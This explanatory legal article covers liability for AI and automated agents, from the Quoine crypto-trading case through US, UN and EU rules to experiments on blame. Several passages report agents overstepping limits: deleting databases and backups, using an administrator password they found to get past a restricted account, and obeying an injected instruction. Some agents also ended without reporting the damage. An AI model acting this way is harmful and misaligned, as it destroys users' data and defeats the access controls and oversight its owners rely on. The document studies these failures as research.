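Quoine lost on breach of contract because the trades were valid and it had reversed them after promising that they were irreversible. The Court of Appeal did not set the amount of damages, because the trial had dealt only with liability. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, since the price had risen so much by 2019 that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

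On appeal, B2C2 lost the breach of trust claim that Thorley had allowed. Someone who holds property on trust must keep it for its real owner, and the property is normally safe if the holder goes bankrupt. The appeal judges found that Quoine had never intended such an arrangement. The bitcoin it stored did not have to match customers' account balances, and Quoine bought more when it ran short. Its risk notice also warned that customers might not get their assets back if it went bankrupt. The judges thought the arrangement resembled a bank deposit, where the bank simply owes the customer money. They did not decide whether bitcoin is property that anyone can hold on trust.

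The company that caused the breakdown therefore has to pay for it. Thorley listed seven steps that would have avoided or probably avoided liability for Quoine, including setting a price limit on forced purchases and checking that customers could afford them. But the majority's rule on mistake does not depend on Quoine's carelessness, and would apply in the same way if the exchange had taken every precaution and a stranger had cut a cable.

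### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that the mistake did not concern a term of the contract, which ruled out relief at common law, but he thought equity was flexible enough to deal with a mistake this fundamental. He proposed that a court should be able to set the contract aside if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances when the trades took place would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

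Mance's argument centred on Boonen's email to Quoine about a breakdown. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could quickly tell that the world price of ether had not risen 250-fold overnight. Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had immediately recognised as the result of an error. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

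The majority did not answer Mance by name, but it rejected a similar argument from Quoine, which had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal. Menon called this wholly artificial. The traders had chosen a method in which nobody would see the terms beforehand. They had not bargained for a chance to review the terms, and he would not give them one afterwards. The email showed what Boonen thought after the trades, when his knowledge no longer counted. Menon added that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would have been unlikely to report one.

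Mance's test handles extreme errors better, because nobody needs to study a programmer's motives to see that a price 250 times too high is wrong. Smaller errors are harder to judge, because a printer at half price might be a mistake or a clearance sale, and a seller who regretted the price would have an incentive to call it a mistake. Undoing a trade can also disrupt later trades that depend on it. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had made sales on nine other exchanges equal to almost a third of the bitcoin involved. Mance noted that B2C2 had not argued that these sales were an obstacle to cancelling the trades, but similar sales might be one in another case.

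### An offer that no programmer foresaw

B2C2's software followed fixed rules, and Thorley expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority's rule would be much harder to apply to a language-model agent. Suppose Digilandmall let such an agent set its prices, and the agent mistook the training template for a price list and offered the printer for S$66.

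The shop would first have to show that it was mistaken about a term. A buyer could argue that the shop chose to let software set prices and so accepted whatever the software offered, much as the majority said of the traders. But Menon limited that point to what a program did within its parameters. If the shop had told its agent never to charge less than S$3,000, it could argue that the offer fell outside those parameters. Its case would be weaker if it had only told the agent to price competitively.

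Assuming that the shop can show this, the result depends on who or what placed the order.

| Buyer of the S$66 printer | Majority's approach | Mance's approach |
|---|---|---|
| A person who realises that the price is wrong | Void | Void |
| An agent told to find a cheap printer, with nobody watching | Contract probably stands, because nobody knew | Voidable, if its user would have seen the error at once |
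| An agent told to look for pricing errors | Probably void, because its user planned to exploit them | Probably void |
| An agent that notes a likely error and buys anyway | Unclear, because the software noticed but no person did | Voidable, if its user would have seen the error at once |

The majority's approach gives people a reason not to check what their software is buying. The six buyers lost because they knew the price was a mistake, but someone whose agent ordered the same printers overnight might keep them. Low and Mik had warned that a rule based on actual knowledge at the time of the contract could exempt everyone who uses automated trading from the doctrine of mistake. Wilful blindness counts as knowledge, so the rule would still cover a user who avoided checking in order not to learn of a mistake, but that motive would be hard to prove if the user claimed to have simply been asleep.

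It is also unclear whose knowledge would matter. Boonen was B2C2's director, its programmer and the person who ran the software. With a purchasing agent, those roles are split among the developer, the vendor and the user. The companies' engineers probably never thought about printers, and it would make little sense to attribute their knowledge to a customer they have never met. The user's knowledge is the better choice, and the majority allowed this by including the person running the program. But a user who gives a short, general instruction reveals much less about what he expected than Boonen did when he entered a price.

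*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the same question of whose mental state matters when an AI system can give different outputs for the same input and no person is involved at the time. Determinism may be the wrong test, however. An engineer can set a language model to give nearly the same answer every time and still have no idea what price it will offer. The majority's rule worked for B2C2 because Boonen's choices explained the price, but it works badly for any software whose programmer can't predict its behaviour, even if that behaviour is repeatable.

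### Proposals for filling the gap

In an article the appeal judges quoted, Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer suggested treating a programmer's intention as continuing for as long as the code stays consistent with it. If the programmer believed when writing the program that a certain kind of mistake ought not to happen, it would not matter that the mistake happened a year later. This deals with the delay between writing a program and making a contract, but it is less useful for a language model, because the user may never have formed any intention about the kind of mistake that occurs.

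Another proposal is to treat software as a legal agent, like an employee who buys goods for a company. Quoine relied on articles by Lauren Scholz and by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that proposed this, though Thorley declined to give a view. The law often treats a company as knowing what its employee learns while making a deal for it. If the same rule applied to software, and a purchasing agent noted that S$66 was probably an error, its user would be treated as knowing this too, and the contract would be void.

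The Hangzhou court that dismissed Liang's claim over a chatbot's promise held the opposite, that an AI could not be the company's agent because it had no legal personality. A court could reach much the same result without calling the software an agent, by holding that a user who lets a program buy for him must accept what its records show at the time of purchase. A note the model wrote at that time would be better evidence than the confessions of the Replit and PocketOS agents, which were written only after someone asked for an explanation. But a rule that relied only on notes would reward vendors whose agents kept fewer of them. Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on what the user would have thought, not on what the software wrote. A United Nations model law on automated contracting instead has a rule for actions that one side could not reasonably have expected.

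Businesses can settle much of this in their contracts. Other exchanges already had terms that let them reverse abnormal trades, and Quoine added one in September 2017. A shop could reserve the right to cancel orders at an obviously wrong price, whether a person or an agent placed them. It would have to bring that term to its customers' attention, as Quoine failed to do with its risk notice, but a customer who leaves the shopping to an agent may never see it.

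## Statutes and model laws that assign a machine's acts to a person

In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges had to adapt old case law to contracts that no person had read. Legislators have tried to settle some of the same questions in advance. An American uniform act and a United Nations model law treat the actions of contracting software as those of the person using it. A Californian statute bars companies from blaming an autonomous AI, and a European directive makes manufacturers pay for defective software even if no one was careless.

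### The American rule for electronic agents

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts statutes for American states to adopt, finished the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* in 1999. Every state except New York has enacted a version. The Act defines an electronic agent as, roughly, a program that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A buyer therefore can't escape an order merely by proving that he didn't know his program had placed it.

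Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person "if it was the act of the person". This is nearly circular, but the official comments explain that a program is a tool with no will of its own, so whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters thought AI might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if it did.

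The shopper whose agent bought a coffee machine could argue that she had used it only to look. The shop would answer that the order came from her account, through software she had chosen. Section 9 requires courts to consider the circumstances, but it doesn't settle whether using a tool for one purpose makes everything it does the user's act. Her dispute with the bank under Regulation E is separate.

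Section 10, as reproduced in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual cancel the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A typical case is a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no review page. To cancel, she must promptly tell the seller about the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have benefited from them. The Maine Legislature's *§9410. Effect of change or error* shows that a seller can't remove this right through its terms.

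The shopper with the coffee machine probably can't use section 10, because her own software made the error. She could fairly reply that if her tool's order counts as her act, its mistake should count as hers too. But most online shops show a confirmation page before payment, and the agent presumably clicked through it. The ordinary law of mistake applies where section 10 doesn't.

### The United Nations model law

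The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide.

Under article 7, the parties to a contract first follow any procedure they have agreed for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have agreed none, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This test suits modern agents better than the American Act's model of a person operating a tool, because a vendor often runs the software while a customer gives it the task. The customer would normally be bound in that case.

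Nobody can deny attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The guide stresses that attribution only identifies the person behind an action and does not decide liability. A user bound by her agent's order can still bring a claim against the agent's vendor.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, limits the rule. One party cannot rely on an automated action that the other "could not reasonably have expected" if it knew, or should have known, that the other did not expect the action. The shop that sold the coffee machine would have seen an ordinary order from a logged-in customer, so the shopper would still be bound. If the agent had ordered 400 machines for delivery to a flat, the shop should have realised that something was wrong.

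Article 8 is stricter on the buyer of a S$66 printer than the majority's approach in *Quoine*, and closer to Lord Mance's, because a buyer who merely ought to have noticed the error can lose the bargain. It is less clear how article 8 applies when a program also does the buying. The guide compares the buyer with a reasonable person in the same situation, but a buyer who was asleep could argue that a reasonable person in his situation would not have seen the price either. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a separate rule on what the user of an automated system intends or knows, but left the question to judges.

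The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, is drafting standard terms for businesses that make contracts through automated systems. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published in May, which the institute has not yet approved.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

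California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, is not limited to contracts. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Few defendants seem to have tried this argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which the argument had succeeded. The committee's example of an attempt was Air Canada's supposed claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal member had partly reconstructed that claim. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have attempted the defence, and describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

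The ban is narrow because a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the comparative fault of others. TechNet, a technology lobby group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill might exclude evidence on these three subjects. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

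Companies have the most room to defend themselves on foreseeability. A vendor can no longer argue that its agent, and not the vendor, wiped a database, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. A jury may find the two arguments hard to tell apart, though the plaintiff can answer the second with evidence, such as earlier complaints about the same command. Comparative fault lets a jury divide responsibility, for instance 70% to the vendor and 30% to a user who switched off the approval prompts. Because the section refers to the fault of a "person or entity", a defendant would struggle to assign a share to the software.

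AB 316 also doesn't create a new legal claim. Plaintiffs, including those suing OpenAI over its agents' break-in, must still prove every element of negligence or whatever else they allege. Defendants can still raise other defences, including a liability cap in a contract.

*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, emphasised chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. But the section does not limit the kind of harm, so it should also apply to a lost database.

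### Defective software in the European Union

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), an injured person need only show that a product was defective and caused the damage, so the claim doesn't depend on whose act a deletion was. The definition of a product now includes software. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive, add that this includes software accessed through the cloud, so a vendor can't avoid liability by calling its agent an online service.

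A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the agent may delete files would not be enough. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This goes further than AB 316, under which a company can still defend itself by showing that the harm was unforeseeable. A European manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this would be hard to prove for an agent that deletes folders, because so many accounts of such deletions have been published.

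The injured person can sue the vendor, the developer of a defective model built into the product, or both, and each can be liable for the whole loss. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue its importer or authorised representative instead. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which would probably protect the volunteers behind OpenClaw.

Proof is also easier than in an ordinary negligence case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Deleting a folder that the user had told the agent to leave alone might count as an obvious malfunction, but deleting one after a vague request to tidy up might not. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,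 the claimant need only show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

The directive covers "destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes". This excludes data used even partly for work, which is stricter than the rule for physical property, excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. If defective software ruined a laptop on which a freelance photographer kept private and professional pictures, she could claim for the laptop and the family pictures, but not for a holiday picture that she also used in her professional portfolio. The recitals justify the stricter rule for data as a way to avoid too many lawsuits.

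The directive also does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article on companies that sell agents under their own brand, points out that these companies will not owe customers for lost money under the directive. The buyer of the unwanted coffee machine would therefore have no claim under it.

### Which products, and in which countries

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The EU corrected the date in May.

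The old directive generally still applies to an agent launched earlier. An update can bring the agent under the new rules if it is a substantial modification, which roughly means that it changes what the product does in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and increases or changes the danger. A new model that gives an agent wider powers might meet this test, but a bug fix would not. The outcome of early lawsuits may well depend on which version of the agent deleted the files.

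EU countries must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament was due to vote on a new product liability law on 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the law had passed. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that German consumers will be able to claim for lost data from 9 December. Austria is late; its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky,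 2026).

A delay in transposing a directive matters because directives are addressed to governments. Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Faccini Dori* (1994), a person generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. An Austrian who lost her files to a new agent in January might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### A thesis and a database

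Suppose a master's student pays €20 a month for an agent and tells it to sort her downloads and leave her thesis alone. The agent deletes the thesis, and she has no backup. She spends €600 on a failed recovery and €400 on another semester's fees, and loses €7,000 in pay because she starts her first job late. In a second case, an agent deletes a company's database by sending a request to the company's hosting provider, as happened to PocketOS.

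| Text | The student's claim | The company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | No effect | No help against the vendor, and possibly a weaker position against the host |
| UNCITRAL model law, where enacted | No effect | The same, unless article 8 applies and the host should have known |
| AB 316 | The vendor loses one excuse | The vendor loses one excuse, but so does the company if its customers sue |
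| Product Liability Directive | Probably succeeds against the manufacturer | None |

The two contract texts don't help the student, because the agent was working on her own disk and not making or performing a contract. They might hurt the company, whose host, Railway, could argue that the deletion request was the company's own act because the company's agent sent it with a valid token. Article 8 would stop Railway from relying on the request only if Railway should have known that the company did not expect it. The request was valid and gave no obvious sign of this, although a request to delete a customer's only live database might be suspicious enough that Railway should have known.

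California's AB 316 gives both claimants the same modest advantage, though their contracts may still limit what they can recover. The company is also a user of AI, so it can't blame an autonomous agent if its own customers sue.

In Germany the student could claim her €8,000 from the manufacturer of an agent launched after the deadline. A contractual cap of twelve months' fees would limit her to €240, but the directive makes such caps ineffective. A court might reduce the award because she kept no backup, but even if it halved her claim, she would receive €4,000. She would probably get nothing for the months of unpaid writing, since the directive leaves non-financial losses to national law. If a free backup had restored the thesis at once, she might have no financial loss to claim.

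She can succeed only if the thesis is not professional data. A doctoral researcher whose university pays for the writing of a thesis might fail for that reason, as William Baude probably would have with his syllabus.

The company cannot claim under the directive because only human beings can claim for damage and because its database was professional. A self-employed bookkeeper is a human being but still could not claim for a professional database. If the company stored family photographs for the public, its customers might have claims against the agent's manufacturer, though a court could decide that the company's commercial use of the photographs made them professional data.

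The exclusion of businesses rests on the assumption that they can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, which is reasonable for a large company but less so for a small firm on a standard monthly plan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove that someone's carelessness had caused an AI system to harm them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Recent incidents with agents have revived the idea. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in late October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

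## Experiments on what limits the damage and whom people blame

Statutes such as California's AB 316 rule out some excuses, but courts must still decide who could have prevented the harm and how to divide the fault. Real deletions are poor evidence on either question because each happened once and several things went wrong together. In late 2026, researchers studied both questions in controlled experiments. They gave agents access to databases of invented orders and asked members of the public to act as jurors.

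### An invented shop with marked records

Kaya and colleagues built databases for a fictional online shop, each with a production area and a staging area. They marked every fiftieth live record as one the shop was legally required to keep. A trial counted as a permanent loss if the agent lost or altered a marked record without good reason and the database's own recovery features could not restore it. The scoring program compared the database before and after each trial and did not use the agent's account of what it had done.

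In one part of the study, a script rather than an AI made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or every row in it, in four widely used databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers repeated the mistakes with different safeguards, including an account with restricted permissions, a filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands, and the minimum backup described in each database's documentation.

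The other part tested live agents on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. The requests sounded routine, and no prompt mentioned the hazard. One request was to free some space because the disk was 95% full, and another was to count cancelled orders during a code freeze.

The agents ran on six small, freely available models, all on one laptop. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a leading commercial agent would make these mistakes, but better evidence of what happens to the data afterwards. Kaya and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their records. However, they make database software, including a commercial product, and no independent person checked the automatic scoring.

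### What decided the damage

Without a backup, the scripted mistakes permanently destroyed marked records in 17 of 21 cases on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With the documented backup, none did. The researchers made each backup just after filling the database, when there was no newer data to lose, so this result mainly confirms that the backup instructions work. A real shop that restored yesterday's copy of an SQLite file would lose any orders placed since then.

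The live agents' results varied more. The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss on five of the nine systems for the four main models.

| Database | Any marked record, default settings | Any marked record, restricted account | Original records only, default settings | Original records only, restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
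| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Agents destroyed marked records in 14.4% of trials on Cassandra, about as often as on MySQL. But Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and under the default settings those snapshots reversed every loss.

The columns for original records leave out a backup copy of the orders, which the researchers had stored beside the live table. Across all nine systems, 215 of the 392 permanent losses under default settings affected only this copy. In 154 of those, the user had told the agent to remove everything except a list of tables that did not include the backup. These agents were following a bad instruction, so the user had in effect requested the deletion. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free disk space.

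Restricting the agent's database account worked well when it blocked the particular command that caused the damage. On Valkey, commands that wipe a whole database caused nearly all the losses of original records, and the restricted account could not run them. On PostgreSQL, the restricted account could still delete rows, as most applications need to, and the loss of original records did not change. When PostgreSQL blocked agents from emptying or deleting a table in the disk-space task, they deleted rows from it instead in 6 of 36 trials. About half of PostgreSQL's losses of original records under default settings happened because the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a customer support note.

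The choice of model affected permanent data loss about as much as the choice of database. Under default settings, the safest of the four main models permanently lost data in 3.0% of trials, and the worst did so in 16.8%. Larger models were not obviously safer, since a model with 35 billion parameters lost data about as often as related models with 4 and 9 billion.

Some agents also used a password they had come across, as in the PocketOS case. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents with restricted accounts saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the user had asked for but that their own account did not allow. Restricting an agent's account is therefore much less effective if the agent can find a password that gives it more access.

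Owners couldn't always rely on the agent to tell them what to restore. At least a fifth of the trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, usually because the agent reached its 15-turn limit before reporting. Kaya and colleagues advise owners to compare the database with an earlier state instead.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Kaya and colleagues did not measure costs, but their results narrow down who that could be.

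For a business that runs its own database, the cheapest protection is probably a backup that the agent's account cannot change or delete. The business, as the user, can set one up from free documentation without knowing which model will fail or why. This counts against owners who keep their only backup in the same place as the data, as PocketOS largely did.

When a hosting company runs the database, it may be able to prevent the loss with less work than its customers could. If 10,000 customers each spent half an hour setting up backups, they would spend 5,000 hours in total. The host could probably change one default setting for all of them in far less time, though it would also have to pay for storage. Cassandra's snapshots show that a default can protect people who have never read the documentation. Railway made a similar change when it began delaying every volume deletion.

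Unlike a host or an administrator, a developer could protect people on every system, including home users who have neither, by making a model less destructive. But even the safest of the main models caused permanent losses in 3% of trials, so people would still need backups. Training is also expensive, although a developer spreads the cost over millions of users.

Calabresi's principle places a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, but it doesn't fully settle who should bear the loss when each party can cheaply prevent a different part of the harm. A user's backup saves the records but doesn't prevent the interruption, so placing the whole loss on users would give vendors and developers less reason to reduce the harm.

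### Dividing fault with and without the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary people divide fault when an AI is involved. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to judge two of four invented cases. Participants first learned a simplified legal test, in which an act counted as fault if a careful person would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

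In the data-loss case, the owner of an online electronics shop persuades his neighbour, a restaurant owner, to share a server. The shop owner manages the server but doesn't label the files, and he ignores two emails from the server company recommending its free backup feature. The neighbour gives an AI the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the disk full, assumes that order records more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without asking. Most of the deleted records belonged to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop owner sues the neighbour, who is the AI's user, and the company that developed and deployed the AI.

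The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.
3. They learned legal rules for turning shares of fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each defendant might have to pay.

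In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Among answers about data loss, 37% gave the AI some fault. One participant gave the AI 65% of the blame because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone, and gave the deployer no separate blame. Another gave the AI 35% of the blame but reasoned that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Participants who thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI.

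In the second phase, participants could no longer assign fault to the AI, an option no real jury has. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the effect with three participants who judged another case, in which an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI. The AI later reproduces parts of it for strangers, and the novelist loses a $100,000 book deal. All three participants had first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they divided the fault without the AI, and what the novelist could collect if each defendant paid only for its own share.

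| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | From the deployer | From both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, while P099 spread it among all three parties. P033 raised the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's. If the editor had no money, the novelist would receive $25,000 less under P033's division than under P167's, although P033 and P167 had originally agreed on everything.

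### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of blame from the AI to the victim or the user "blame leakage", and they measure it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of the AI's blame. By this measure, P167's answer had no leakage, while P099's leaked 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. Among those 71, blame leaked only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17.

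The proportional measure assumes that the remaining parties keep the same shares relative to one another. In the example, the victim, deployer and user originally held 85% of the fault, so each share is divided by 0.85:

- victim: 10 ÷ 0.85 = 11.8%
- deployer: 40 ÷ 0.85 = 47.1%
- user: 35 ÷ 0.85 = 41.2%

P099's answer matches these figures after rounding, so it contains no proportional leakage. P033 gave the victim about 13 points more than this and the user about 4 points more. Only 26 of 95 answers, or 27%, showed leakage of this kind. (Two answers had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale.)

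The two percentages differ because only the absolute measure counts it as leakage when a participant divides the AI's share among the other three in proportion to the shares they already held. Anyone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee will prefer the absolute measure. The proportional measure resembles how American courts usually redistribute the share of a defendant who can't pay. It is also better evidence that participants turned against the victim or the user, since P099 did not turn against either. Some participants may have changed their division of fault on second thought, and the study can't rule this out because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still included.

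Either figure shows a limit of AB 316. The statute stops a company from blaming its autonomous AI, but it does not require jurors to assign the company the blame they would otherwise have assigned to the AI.

### The value of one percentage point

Under one common rule in some American states, a victim who bears half the fault or more receives nothing. Under another, a defendant who bears more than half can also be made to pay the other defendant's share. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that jurors who knew about such thresholds would adjust their fault percentages to help the victim.

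Of 258 answers from people who learned a rule with a threshold, only 10 (3.9%) crossed it in the third phase, one of those to the victim's disadvantage. Among people who learned rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 answers (2.3%) crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect by itself. Taken together, they raised the share of outcomes favourable to the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 7.6.

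One participant in the data-loss case assigned the shop owner 50% of the fault for ignoring the emails about backups. After learning that 50% would bar the owner from any payment, the participant lowered the figure to 49% and gave the same reasons almost word for word. This change would raise the owner's maximum award from nothing to $51,000. None of the participants who moved their figure across a threshold and explained their answer mentioned the money.

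Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely let a victim collect the whole award from either a careless deployer or a careless user, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just so the victim can collect from the richer one. This would help when some of the blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when the victim himself is blamed.

These effects might be larger or smaller in a courtroom. Participants read one paragraph about each case and answered alone, online. All of them had a university degree, unlike most American adults. No lawyer argued that the AI's conduct was the company's own or emphasized the ignored emails, and no other juror challenged anyone's percentages. The researchers also settled some disputed points in advance, for example by telling participants that the deployer had no duty to check who owned the files. Lawyers and deliberation might reduce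 the leakage, or increase it if the company had the better lawyer.

### The moral crumple zone

Long before AI agents, people blamed human operators for the failures of automated systems that the operators had only limited control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

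One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still reported human error as the main cause.

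*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The paper argues that the same pattern occurs in products that keep a "human in the loop": liability shifts to users, and providers disclaim responsibility for harm.

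An agent's approval prompts can create a moral crumple zone, because users approve nearly all of them and the vendor can then blame the user for approving the action. The idea fits Alexey Grigorev's case less well. He had turned off the prompts and knew what `terraform destroy` did, which gave him more real control than the operators at Three Mile Island had. A fair judgement of a user depends on whether someone in the same position, seeing the same information, could reasonably have stopped the harm.

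The neighbour in the data-loss case fits Elish's description quite well, because he had no technical skills and did not manage the server. The shop owner fits it less well, since he never operated the AI. Blame leakage is therefore broader than the moral crumple zone, because it can include blaming the person who suffered the loss.

In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues found that agents did not reliably act in their owners' interests and often obeyed outsiders, which complicates the common practice of holding an agent's owner responsible. Harm is even harder to trace to a person when one agent triggers another. Shapira and colleagues ask builders and deployers to state what human oversight exists and what it can plausibly achieve. Such a statement would make it harder to blame owners for not using control they never had.

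### When people blame the machine, and whom they expect to pay

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame the human or the AI more. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) compared teams of a human and an AI with teams of two humans doing identical work. When both members shared moral responsibility, people shifted it from the AI to the human, which is consistent with Elish.

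*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found that people put more blame on whoever made the harmful choice. British and American participants were given a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they blamed the AI at 78 and the user at 45. In another version, where the user ordered the hacking, they blamed the user at 87 and the AI at 47. The first story is much closer to an unrequested action, so the result suggests that people may blame users less for such actions than the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict.

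People still held humans to a higher standard. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack the banks, participants rated the human's blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Participants also blamed the user less when the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, even though this version also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. Blame for the AI hardly changed. A news report that never mentions the developer may therefore lead readers to blame the user more.

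These ratings are easier to give than a verdict, because participants could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less. Nguyen and colleagues had participants divide 100% of the blame, and then removed the AI as an option.

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked 572 people what damages users and developers should pay in 37 scenarios. Participants held both legally responsible but expected developers to pay more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Lima and colleagues found that people strongly blame both developers and users for harm caused by algorithms.

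Many people would therefore reject contract terms that leave users with nearly the whole loss. But the payment study covered users and developers, not victims who had neglected their backups. The shop owner in the data-loss case still received an average of 41% of the fault in the second phase, so he would bear about $41,000 of his $100,000 loss even if both defendants could pay.
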